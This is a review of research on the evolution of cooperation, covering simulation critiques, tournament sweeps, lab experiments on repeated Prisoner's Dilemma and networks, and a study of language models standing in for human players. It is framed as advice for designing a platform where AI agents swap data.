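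Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, collects counterexamples to the rest. In the best known, the game theorist Ken Binmore avoided hand-picking entrants by starting with every strategy up to a fixed level of complexity. He represented strategies as finite automata, simple machines whose current state determines whether they cooperate or defect and whose next state depends on the co-player's move. Only 26 of these have at most two states, and they include tit for tat and grim trigger. When all 26 compete in an evolutionary simulation, the winner is grim trigger, which cooperates until the co-player defects and then always defects.

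Binmore's result refutes the general claim that forgiveness is advantageous. It doesn't show that a designer should install grim trigger, which does badly once agents make mistakes. Including all 26 automata in the starting population is also a modeling choice that real populations need not match.

Arnold also gives a counterexample to the advice to make relationships last. In a simulation by the sociologist Rudolf Schüßler, agents can leave their partners after any round. Cheats can exploit a partner and leave, but they must then find a new one in a pool that consists mostly of other cheats, because cooperators tend to stay together. Cooperation therefore survives even though no one is forced to continue. For a data-swapping platform that agents can leave, this model may be more realistic than one with a fixed continuation probability.

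Arnold also complains that these models have hardly ever explained a real case. The standard example of success is Manfred Milinski's 1987 experiment with sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes leave the shoal in pairs to inspect a predator. Milinski used a mirror to give a single fish an apparent partner. When the image stayed behind, the real fish stopped advancing, and he concluded that the fish were playing something like tit for tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Critics replied that a fish might keep going beside a partner because it is less likely to be eaten than when it is alone. Ten years later Milinski and Parker concluded that the data couldn't settle whether the behaviour was cooperative at all. Researchers can misread platform logs in the same way. Two agents that always send clean data at the same time may be reciprocating, or they may use the same cleaning software.

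Arnold (2006), in *The Dark Side of the Force*, sets two main conditions for a simulation to explain anything:

- it includes all the causally relevant factors, or at least all the known ones;
- its results stay the same within the measurement error of its inputs.

The stickleback model failed because nobody could measure how much reproductive success a fish gained or lost by advancing. A model of agents on a platform can fail for the same reason. If the platform's operator can only place the continuation probability between 0.45 and 0.55, that range includes the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5, so neither cooperation nor its absence would count for or against the model.

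These conditions apply to explanations, but the one on measurement error also applies to advice. In *What's wrong with social simulations?*, Arnold (2014) doesn't require a model used for advice to predict what unadvised agents do, but considers it dangerous to follow the advice if small changes in the model's inputs change its results.

### What a demonstrated possibility is worth

In *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, the philosopher Archie Fields III rejects Arnold's claim that such models lack empirical support. He cites the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who drew on ethnography, biology and psychological experiments to model how strong reciprocity could evolve. (Strong reciprocators cooperate, and punish those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off.) Fields thinks Arnold sets the standard for empirical support too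 high and overlooks what we can learn from models about the constraints on mechanisms such as kin selection and group selection.

Arnold is partly discussing different research from Bowles and Gintis. He criticizes Axelrod's tournaments and their direct descendants, and grants that much later research avoids their faults. Bowles and Gintis show that a model of cooperation can incorporate evidence, but this doesn't support tournaments designed without any.

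Fields adds his own criticism that simulated agents start out able to cooperate or defect, so the models can't show what abilities cooperation requires. For example, an agent that swaps data may be willing to send clean data but unable to recognise it.

A more modest defence is that a simulation can be useful just by showing that something is possible. Arnold accepts this if the possibility is surprising, if it fills the last gap in an otherwise good explanation, or if the mechanism can in principle be identified in a real setting. He doubts that most Axelrod-style simulations qualify. The folk theorem had already established that repetition can support cooperation, so another simulation showing the same thing adds little.

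Arnold cites Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as a simulation that does qualify. Households on a checkerboard move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and segregated districts form even if everyone would be happy in a mixed one. Researchers can ask real households about their tolerance, and the outcome barely changes when the tolerance threshold or the population size changes. Later research suggests that people respond to how they expect a neighbourhood to change, not to its present mix. Arnold concludes that Schelling's central assumption is wrong, but he still prefers a model that evidence can contradict.

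Showing that an outcome is possible is more useful for warning a designer of failure than for guaranteeing success. One realistic run in which reciprocating agents fall into endless retaliation refutes the claim that reciprocity always keeps a platform working, while one run in which they cooperate shows only that the design is worth testing.

### Sweeps over entrants and settings

When a result might depend on particular conditions, the obvious remedy is to vary them. Knight and colleagues took 209 strategies that had not been in Axelrod's second tournament and added every possible combination of one, two, three or four of them to it, which made almost 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one added strategy, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

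That is limited evidence of robustness, because even with four newcomers the original 63 strategies make up 94% of the field. When Knight and colleagues entered all 272 strategies together, the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Researchers had used machine learning to train most of the strategies that ranked above it. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a similar result from a field of 176, in which tit for tat didn't win once in 50,000 repetitions.

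Noise changes the results even without new entrants. When each move has a 1% chance of being flipped, average cooperation in the original field drops from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program comes tenth, still ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues concede that this test is a little unfair, since the entrants would have written different programs if they had known about the noise.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran the broadest set of tournaments so far in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They made 11,400 random draws of between 3 and 195 strategies from a library of 195, and also randomized the match length and other settings. They ran each draw through four kinds of tournament, with and without noise and with a fixed or random ending, for a total of 45,600 tournaments. No strategy did well in all four kinds. They also examined what the winners had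 in common and revised Axelrod's advice.

| | Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | Don't try to outscore the co-player | Be a little envious |
| Defecting first | Never | Never, if there is no noise or matches are long |
| Reciprocity | Return both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches, be generous under noise |
| Cleverness | Avoid it | It's fine |
| Surroundings | No rule | Match the population's average rate of cooperation |

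In an earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), about a third of the field finishes ahead of tit for tat in a typical tournament with fixed match lengths and no noise.

The results of a sweep also depend on the range it covers. The 2020 version let the noise level fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a strategy called Grumpy performed best under noise. But when the level exceeds 0.5, agents do the opposite of what their rule prescribes more than half the time, and Glynatsi and Knight found that the top strategies ranked so high because of those tournaments. The 2024 version limits noise to 10%, and DBS, a strategy designed for noisy matches, wins. A designer who wants to use a sweep should first estimate the error rate on the real platform and then look at the results near it.

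The choice of strategies has a similar effect. Ten of the top 15 strategies in standard tournaments had been trained against a subset of the library from which Glynatsi and colleagues drew the opponents, so their success was to be expected. The library is a collection of rules that academics and enthusiasts found interesting. Drawing from it at random gives each rule the same chance of appearing, which there is no reason to expect on a platform where two or three companies supply most of the agents.

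Entrants may coordinate with each other. At the 2004 anniversary tournament, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 strategies that recognised each other and sacrificed their own scores to raise a teammate's, and three of them took the top three places. A company with many agents on one platform could do the same. A sweep that varies only the strategies of single agents will not reveal this coordination, no matter how many tournaments it includes.

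### Agreement between models, and building a model again

All 45,600 tournaments used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, so even a result they agree on may not hold under other payoffs. The result of the three-strategy tournament above reversed when one payoff changed. Modellers can also compare models built on different assumptions, which philosophers call derivational robustness analysis. If a result persists when they replace one unrealistic assumption with another, such as Schelling's checkerboard with some other layout, that is a reason to think the result doesn't depend on the assumption and would also hold in a real city.

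Arnold calls this a potentially dangerous leap, because a real city differs from every layout anyone has tried. He is right that agreement among models proves nothing about an assumption they all share. Agreement is still informative about the assumptions that vary, though disagreement is often more so.

Martin Nowak and Robert May found that agents without memory could keep cooperating if they interacted only with their neighbours on a grid. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance then showed that this result depended on all the agents updating at once. When the agents updated one at a time, no clusters of cooperators formed.

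Details like this often go unreported and come to light when someone else tries to rebuild the model, which doesn't happen often. Arnold cites a survey of 279 articles with agent-based models published between 1998 and 2008, only 44 of which told readers where to find the model. He also points out that repeating a simulation is less valuable than repeating an experiment, because it can only expose programming errors and doesn't add evidence about the world as a repeated experiment does. Repeating a simulation is therefore part of verification.

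Danny Champion's entry came second in Axelrod's second tournament, but Knight and colleagues found that the surviving code fails to reset one of its variables between matches. When the error is corrected, the entry comes 12th. Nobody knows whether the error affected the original ranking.

*Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Radax and Rengs, 2009) describes an attempt to reproduce a well-known model by Joshua Epstein. In the model, 100 agents start on a grid of 900 squares whose edges wrap around. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects. In every period it moves to a free neighbouring square if there is one, plays one round with each neighbour and adds up its payoffs, some of which are negative. An agent whose total falls below zero dies, and one whose total passes a threshold can have offspring with the same strategy. Epstein found that cooperators came to dominate,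 although the agents remember nothing and can't recognise defectors.

Radax and Rengs got no answer from Epstein, so they worked from his published description. They identified seven points that were ambiguous or worth testing, such as whether dead agents leave the grid at once or at the end of the period. Two options for each point give 2⁷ = 128 versions of the model. They ran each version 30 times under each of two of Epstein's settings, one with death from old age and one without, for 7,680 runs in total. Only one version matched his numbers without death from old age, and it had all agents updating at once, which contradicts his description. Seven versions matched with death from old age, but no version matched in both settings.

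Cooperation survived under a wide range of assumptions, as Epstein had claimed, but how much survived depended heavily on the timing of agents' actions. Two versions with death from old age differed only in whether agents completed their turns one after another or went through each step together. The first ended with an average of 804 cooperators and 100 defectors, and the second with 467 and 431. Defectors outnumbered cooperators in some other versions where agents went through each step together. Changing the random number generator made no difference.

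A designer could use Epstein's model to argue that cooperation doesn't always require memory, but not to forecast that nine in ten agents will cooperate. To make even a rough forecast with it, the designer would need to know whether agents on the real platform act in turn or all at once.

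## Laboratory experiments with people as tests of the models

Modellers can discover that a result depends on an assumption, such as agents acting in turn, without knowing whether it is true. An experimenter can test the assumption by having two groups of people play the same game with one difference between the groups. The experimenter sets the payoffs and pays people by their points, so there is little doubt about which game they are playing, at least if they care mainly about money. Experiments can then test two of the assumptions behind the advice to the data-swapping platform: that agents behave as they do in the model, and that they reach the cooperative equilibrium.

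In 2005, Pedro Dal Bó tested the claim that cooperation depends on not knowing when a match will end. He compared matches that ended at random with matches of the same expected length that had a known last round. People cooperated significantly more when the ending was random, and the length of the match can't explain the difference. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette also covers a later experiment in which people paid into a common fund. They contributed no more when the ending was random, but their contributions fell further between the first and last rounds when they knew which round was the last.

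### Repetition matters more to experienced players

In the first experiments, repetition appeared to have little effect on cooperation. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan varied the probability d that a match would continue after each round, and found that 19% of people cooperated in the first round at d = 0.105, 30% at 0.5 and 36% at 0.895. Each person played only one match under each condition, against a programmed opponent.

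Later experimenters let people play many matches under the same conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 such papers, covering 2,415 people, 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, and 157,170 choices. They used these data to estimate how many people would cooperate in the first round of a match with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

| | d = 0.105 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.895 |
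|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Raising d from 0.105 to 0.895 adds 13 percentage points in the first match and 61 in the fifteenth. The last row is less certain than the others because fewer than half of the people played that many matches. Dal Bó and Fréchette also co-wrote the papers that supplied the data for 73% of the people, but their main results hold in the other researchers' data.

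The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly, and the effect is clearer once people have learned what happens to cooperators and defectors. A platform that ran a short pilot with people would probably underestimate the effect that longer relationships can have on cooperation.

### Why a possible equilibrium is a poor forecast

Below the grim-trigger threshold, where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that cooperation falls to low levels as people gain experience. They concluded that a cooperative equilibrium is necessary for experienced people to cooperate. In the pooled data, 14% of people cooperate in the first round of the seventh match when there is no such equilibrium, and 49% do when there is.

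The 49% is an average over very different results. In one treatment above the threshold 86% cooperated, and in another almost nobody did. Rescaled, the second treatment is the data-swapping game at d = 0.75, except that an agent that cooperates while its co-player defects loses 15 points instead of getting 0. The grim-trigger threshold is still 0.5, because the calculation assumes each agent is certain its co-player will start by cooperating. Real players aren't certain, and the possible loss of 15 points discourages them from cooperating.

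Risk dominance is a stricter test that allows for this doubt. Suppose the co-player is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger earns at least as much as always defecting against that mixture. With the original payoffs, multiplying both expected totals by 2(1 − d) gives

3 + d ≥ 6 − 4d, so d ≥ 0.6.

This threshold is the continuation probability at which the tipping point in the evolutionary calculation was 50%, because tit for tat and grim trigger earn the same against these opponents. If the lone cooperator loses 15, the threshold rises to 0.9, and a treatment with d = 0.75 is well below it.

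In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder added newer experiments to the collection because they needed them to fit a learning model. Their 161 sessions show that the equilibrium threshold alone does little to predict cooperation.

| Condition | Sessions | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperative equilibrium | 20 | 10.5% |
| Cooperative equilibrium, not risk dominant | 28 | 18.6% |
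| Cooperation risk dominant | 113 | 53.6% |

A data-swapping platform with d = 0.55 would pass the equilibrium test and still belong in the middle row.

Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In one treatment with d = 0.875 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.8, only about a third of people cooperated in the first round of the seventh match. Dal Bó and Fréchette explain more by treating the tipping point as a continuous measure. In the data-swapping game, an agent should cooperate at d = 0.6 if it thinks the chance of meeting a grim-trigger agent is above 50%, but at d = 0.9 a chance of 6% is enough. Where cooperation is risk dominant, people cooperate more as this required chance falls.

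The experiments give designers a reason to leave a wide margin above the threshold when the agents' operators don't know what the other side has installed.

### The rule for networks

Evolutionary models such as Nowak and May's predicted that even agents without memory could keep cooperating if they met only their neighbours. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, gave the condition for this. If a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour and each neighbour receives a benefit b, natural selection favours cooperation when

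b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours.

The rule assumes that strategies change in a particular way. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's biological description, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. Among people or software, this would mean that one agent at a time drops its strategy and copies a neighbour, and that neighbours who earn more are more likely to be copied.

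A ring, where everyone has two neighbours, shows where the condition comes from. Where a row of cooperators meets a row of defectors, the last cooperator gives up 2c and gets b from the cooperator behind it, so it earns b − 2c. The cooperator behind it earns 2b − 2c. The first defector earns b, and the defector behind it earns 0.

- If the first defector drops its strategy, it can copy a cooperator earning b − 2c or a defector earning 0. It is more likely to become a cooperator if b > 2c.
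- If the last cooperator drops its strategy, it can copy a cooperator earning 2b − 2c or a defector earning b. It is more likely to remain a cooperator under the same condition, b > 2c.

The cooperators therefore tend to spread when b/c is above 2, the number of neighbours. They earn less than defectors at the border of their cluster, but they earn enough inside it to be worth copying.

### People who don't copy success

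In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) measured how people change strategy on a lattice, a grid on which each player interacts with the adjacent players. People often switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using, which the paper calls exploration. Many models had assumed that this was rare. Exploration damages cooperation on networks because someone in the middle of a cluster of cooperators may defect for no visible reason. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), including Traulsen, analysed 400 players in 25 groups. Players in 15 groups stayed in place on the lattice, while those in the other 10 had new neighbours after every round. The fixed lattice did not promote cooperation.

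An earlier lattice experiment, reported in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), had suggested what people do instead of copying. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) put the observed behaviour into a model, which predicted the same level of cooperation on any network as in a population without one. Other models had predicted that cooperation would be especially favoured by heterogeneous networks, where a few players have many neighbours and most have few.

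In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues tested these predictions against each other with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 at 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 students on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a heterogeneous network with two to 16 neighbours each. Players chose one action per round for all their neighbours. In each pairing, two cooperators earned 7 points each, a lone defector earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 in which the experimenters shuffled everyone's neighbours each round.

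Cooperation on both fixed networks started near 60%, fell quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. The two curves were almost identical, as the model based on human behaviour had predicted. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which re-ran the experiment with language models, gives averages for the same human data. On the lattice, people cooperated in 37% of rounds with fixed neighbours and 29% with shuffled neighbours. On the heterogeneous network, the figures were 41% and 32%. Fixed neighbours may have raised cooperation a little, but the shuffled rounds came second, so the students may simply have become more inclined to defect by then.

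The students' individual choices explain why the shape of the network made no difference. Their screens showed what each neighbour had earned, but differences in earnings didn't predict their next move, so they weren't following the copying rule from which the network prediction comes. Their own last move and the number of neighbours who had cooperated did predict it. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. Students who had just defected paid little attention to their neighbours' cooperation, and may even have defected more when surrounded by cooperators. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call such players moody conditional cooperators.

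### An effect where the rule is met

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) offered a different explanation. The theory had never predicted that networks would always help cooperation, and most of the experiments had used payoffs too low for the number of neighbours each player had.

They first arranged 109 Yale students in rings, giving each student two neighbours, and set the benefit of cooperating at six times the cost. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the experimenters shuffled them. The difference in cooperation was significant in the second half of the session (p = 0.039), but there were only 13 sessions.

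The second experiment tested the rule itself. Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online and combined benefit-to-cost ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours. Each of the nine combinations had four sessions of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In the three combinations with b/c > k, clusters of cooperators formed, and cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. In the other six, it kept falling. Cooperation in the last round was also higher when b/c was above k than when the two were equal, which suggests that the boundary is about where the rule puts it. Shuffling players' positions made cooperation decline even when b/c was above k.

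Comparing this with the earlier experiments requires a version of b/c for payoffs that don't split into a cost and a benefit. The equivalent ratio is (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for defecting alone, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. For the Aragón payoffs, it is 17/3, or about 5.7.

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Rule met | Stable cooperation on fixed network |
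|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 5.7 | 8 | No | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.7 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, heterogeneous | 5.7 | 3.1 on average | Yes | No |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | No | No |

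Rand and colleagues object that the Aragón experiment ran each network only once. The objection is fair because players in a network react to one another, so 625 players on one lattice provide only a single observation of how cooperation develops there. Rand and colleagues also suspect that teenagers explore more than older players. Neither point does much to explain away the decision rules, which come from more than 60,000 choices with fixed neighbours.

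The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if b/c > k works for a reason other than imitation, and Rand and colleagues suggest one. A cooperator with k neighbours pays kc and receives b from each neighbour who cooperates, so when b > kc, one cooperating neighbour is enough to prevent a loss. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would behave as the rule predicts without copying anybody. Exploration also depends on the payoffs. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1% of the time when the rule wasn't met and 5.1% when it was, so exploration may partly be a sensible response to unfavourable payoffs.

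Ordinary reciprocity could also explain the cooperation, since fixed neighbours meet repeatedly. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation had declined in many experiments with fixed neighbours. The algebra also supports their reply. If everyone on the network plays grim trigger, the threshold is d ≥ c/b however many neighbours there are, but in the experiment, satisfying b/c > k still mattered after controlling for b/c.

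The rule has thus predicted people's behavior on small rings well, but it remains doubtful that people behave as the imitation model behind it assumes. The rule also covers only fixed networks. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their links often, because they dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. A platform on which agents choose their partners seems closer to that experiment than to one on a fixed network.

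### Agents programmed to imitate

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to people and allow that networks may still matter elsewhere, for example among microbes. AI agents could be another exception. If a designer programs agents to copy successful neighbours, the model isn't undermined by the finding that Spanish students don't do this. The designer doesn't need to test the model against human psychology, but does have to check several other things.

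The result depends on the exact copying rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues analyse three rules separately. A programmer could describe all three as "imitate successful neighbours", but they give different results on a ring. If an agent drops its strategy and copies one of its two neighbours, the threshold for b/c is 2. If it also counts its own strategy as a candidate, weighted by its own payoff, the threshold becomes 4 when payoffs shift the odds only slightly. If it picks one neighbour at random and copies it only if that neighbour earned more, cooperation shrinks however large the benefit is. This is because the defector at the border between the two groups earns b and the cooperator earns b − 2c, so cooperators copy defectors and never the reverse.

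The payoffs and the number of partners also need measuring. The data-swapping payoffs give a ratio of 7/3, which is enough when each agent has two partners but too little when each has three. Errors raise the required ratio. Rand and colleagues calculate that with 5.1% exploration, it must exceed 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. On those figures the data-swapping platform would fail even with two partners per agent, so its designer would want to know how often agents depart from the strategy they have copied.

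Agents also need to see what their neighbours earn. The laboratory software displays these earnings, but on the platform only the company that received a dataset knows what it was worth. If agents report their own earnings, a company can exaggerate its agent's earnings so that other agents copy its strategy.

The network experiments, like the model, also require each player to take the same action towards all neighbours in a round. An agent on a real platform can send clean data to one partner and junk to another. It is then playing a separate repeated game with each partner, and the designer should go back to the thresholds for pairs.

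Finally, someone has to make sure that the agents keep following the copying rule. With b = 6 and c = 1, a cooperator between two cooperators earns 10 per round. A company that secretly replaces its agent's copying rule with permanent defection earns 12 per round for as long as both neighbours keep cooperating. The designer can rule this out for its own agents by reading their code, but for everyone else's agents it needs logs that show how each agent's strategy changes after its neighbours' payoffs change.

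### Stakes, memory, copies and speed

Even a flawless experiment with people cannot show what counts as a payoff for a software agent. The students in Aragón earned between 2.49 and 40.48 euros, and the online players earned an average of 93 cents on top of a three-dollar fee. Rand and colleagues cite studies in which people played similarly online and in the laboratory, although the online stakes were about a tenth as large. This suggests that small payments can be adequate in experiments with people. But a program has no use for money, and its payoffs depend on its objective or instructions.

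People also differ from software in how they remember. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder find that, after the opening round of a match, a rule based only on the previous round describes average play well. Software may keep a full record of every partner or lose everything when a session ends. This matters because repetition affected beginners and experienced players so differently. An agent that starts afresh in every match can't learn across matches as people did, while one that shares records with other agents may have experience to draw on in its first match.

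Unlike human subjects, many AI agents can be copies of one another. In Aragón, some students nearly always cooperated and others hardly ever did, and one student's misunderstanding could barely change an average over more than 600 people. If a company runs a thousand copies of one agent, they can all misread a message in the same way. Copies that recognise each other may also have little reason to doubt what their partner will do. The risk-dominance threshold is based on a 50% chance of meeting a defector, so it could be too strict when copies meet each other but still apply when they meet a stranger.

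Programs can play much faster than people, which makes it harder to know which part of an experiment to use. The students had 20 seconds per round, and the session took about an hour. Simple programs could play as many rounds in a few seconds, so the slow decline in cooperation seen in Aragón could be over before the operator saw the first report. The evidence that b/c > k works with four neighbours comes from games of 15 rounds, which would cover only the first moments after launch on a platform running such programs.

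## Matching averages, differences between individuals and decision rules

When people play a cooperation game over many rounds, a modeller can compare a model with the average amount of cooperation, the differences between players, and the players' decision rules. A model can match the average well and the other two badly. A platform operator who wants to suspend the agents that send the most junk needs to know how many such agents there are, and one who wants to change their behaviour needs to know what they respond to.

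### An average that few players contribute

*Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Wunder, Suri and Watts, 2013) tested a range of simple models on a game in which people decide how much to contribute to a common pool. Each game had 24 players and lasted ten rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and contributed some, all or none of them. The software multiplied each contribution and split it equally between the contributor and five network neighbours. The group earned most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned more by keeping the points.

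The data came from 73 games with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In 23 games all the players were human. In the other 50, a computer took four of the positions and always contributed everything or always contributed nothing.

One of the models has three parameters and predicts a player's next contribution as

β₁ × (own last contribution) + β₂ × D × (neighbours' average last contribution), with D = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

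Here n is the number of rounds left, including the current one, and γ is higher for players who care more about later rounds. D falls to 1 in the last round, when the player no longer benefits from keeping the neighbours generous. For a player with β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5 who has just given 10 points while the neighbours averaged 5, the model predicts a contribution of about 7 in the second round and 6 in the tenth.

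Wunder and colleagues scored these predictions by their root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It is in the same units as the prediction and gives large errors more weight than a plain average would. With separate parameters for each player, the three-parameter model had an error of 1.82 points on games left out of the fitting. None of the six other models did better by more than 0.02. In a round-by-round plot, the simulated average contributions are hard to distinguish from the real ones.

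The individual contributions look different. Most people gave either 10 points or nothing, and over the rounds more and more of them gave nothing. They tended to jump from a very high contribution to a very low one. The model's generous players reduce their contributions a little at a time, so they end up giving middling amounts, which few real players did.

Wunder and colleagues measured this mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a model's distribution matches the real one and grows when people often do things the model treats as rare. The three-parameter model scored 1.83. The measure is logarithmic, so this score means that the contributions people made were typically about six times as common in the data as in the simulation (e^1.83 ≈ 6.2).

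The remedy kept the average prediction but turned it into a probability. If the original model predicts 6 points from someone who last gave 10, the stochastic version has that player give 10 again with a probability of about 0.6 and otherwise usually nothing, with a small chance of a random contribution between 1 and 10. The average is still 6, but hardly anyone gives 6. Wunder and colleagues fitted the models to half of the games, tested them on the other half, and averaged the scores over the four treatments.

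| Model | Parameters | Divergence from real contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Three-parameter model | 3 | 1.83 |
| Best model without chance | 4 | 1.52 |
| Stochastic version of the three-parameter model | 5 | 0.48 |
| Stochastic baseline that ignores neighbours | 3 | 0.59 |
| Learning model that favours actions with high payoffs | 4 | 1.12 |

In the baseline, players repeat their last contribution with a fixed probability, whatever their neighbours do. It is a null model, a deliberately simple model that a serious one should beat. Letting players jump accounts for most of the improvement, lowering the score from 1.83 to 0.59. Taking account of the neighbours and the remaining rounds lowers it only to 0.48. Without the baseline, a reader might have credited the whole improvement to the model's account of reciprocity.

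Root mean squared error can even favour the wrong model. Suppose a player gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. A model that always predicts 5 is off by 5 every time, so its error is 5. A simulated player who behaves exactly like the real one is right half the time and off by 10 the other half, so its error is √50, about 7.1. When Wunder and colleagues scored the stochastic models' simulated moves one by one, the errors were much higher than those of the models that had got the distribution wrong.

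### Language models in place of students

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they replaced the students from the Aragón network experiment with language models. They tested nine open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In the first comparison, each model in turn controlled every player on the lattice. In each round, an agent received a prompt with its own and its neighbours' last choices and payoffs, then chose "green" or "brown". The colours stood for cooperating and defecting, to make the models less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers also told the models in the prompt that their neighbours were human, which substantially affected the models' choices.

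The nine models cooperated at very different rates. Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the students, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its close match to the students' average on the lattice is therefore partly a result of selection, since the best of nine models may come fairly close even if none behaves much like a person. The heterogeneous network is a more independent test, but an easy one, because the students had behaved almost identically on both networks.

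The next table gives the share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| | Students | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Heterogeneous network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, shuffled neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Heterogeneous network, shuffled neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

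Llama 4 matched the students reasonably well at the level of the whole group. Its cooperation rate fell early and then levelled off, as theirs had, and the shape of the network made little difference. On the lattice, the root mean squared error of its round-by-round cooperation rate was 0.098, or about 10 percentage points.

The individual agents on the lattice were far too similar. A student one standard deviation below the average cooperated in 20% of rounds, and one that far above it in 54%. For the agents these figures are 22% and 36%. Even identical coins would produce nearly that much variation. If every agent had flipped a coin with a 29.1% chance of cooperation in each of the 51 rounds, luck alone would have given a standard deviation of

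√(0.291 × 0.709/51) ≈ 0.064,

compared with the 0.069 that the simulation produced. On the heterogeneous network the agents differed almost as much as the students, perhaps because some had two neighbours and others had 16. The students differed just as much on the lattice, where everyone had four.

The agents' decision rules matched the students' even less closely. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate in the next round for each share of cooperating neighbours, separately for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. On the lattice, the root mean squared error between the students' and agents' curves was 0.397 after cooperation and 0.237 after defection. After defecting, the agents also responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from the students.

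A rule can be wrong by 40 percentage points and still give an average that is wrong by only eight, and the study's other figures help to explain why. Students on the lattice repeated their last choice 64% of the time, so they switched 36% of the time. Over 51 rounds, switches from cooperation to defection must roughly balance switches in the other direction, so each kind happened about 18% of the time. Cooperative moves were 36.8% of the total, so defection followed about half of them (18/36.8). The second column below shows the same calculation for Llama 4, which switched 42% of the time.

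| Chance of cooperating next | Students | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperating | 51% | 28% |
| After defecting | 28% | 30% |

After defecting, students and agents cooperated about equally often, although their curves slope in opposite directions. The agents were too cooperative in some neighbourhoods and not cooperative enough in others, and these errors cancelled out. Students were much more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting, while the agents' last move made hardly any difference. This second error lowers the agents' average, but it affects only the minority of moves that follow cooperation.

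Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced some agents with ones that chose at random, since some students might have played that way. With 20% random agents, the error after cooperation fell from 0.397 to 0.255. The error in the round-by-round average was lowest, at 0.049, when 60% of the agents were random. A modeller who looked only at that error would conclude that most agents in the best available model of the students choose at random. The error may have fallen partly because random agents cooperate half the time, which raises an average that was too low.

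### What a weighted coin can match

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare how cooperation varied across individuals. For two groups of equal size, each ranked from least to most cooperative, the distance is the average difference in cooperation rate between members of the same rank. Suppose two people never cooperate and two cooperate 80% of the time, while four agents all cooperate 40% of the time. Both groups average 40%, but the members at every rank differ by 40 percentage points, so the distance is 0.4. The measure can therefore detect that a model lacks very cooperative or very uncooperative individuals even when the averages match. Because it ignores when each player cooperates and what they are responding to, it doesn't detect a wrong decision rule.

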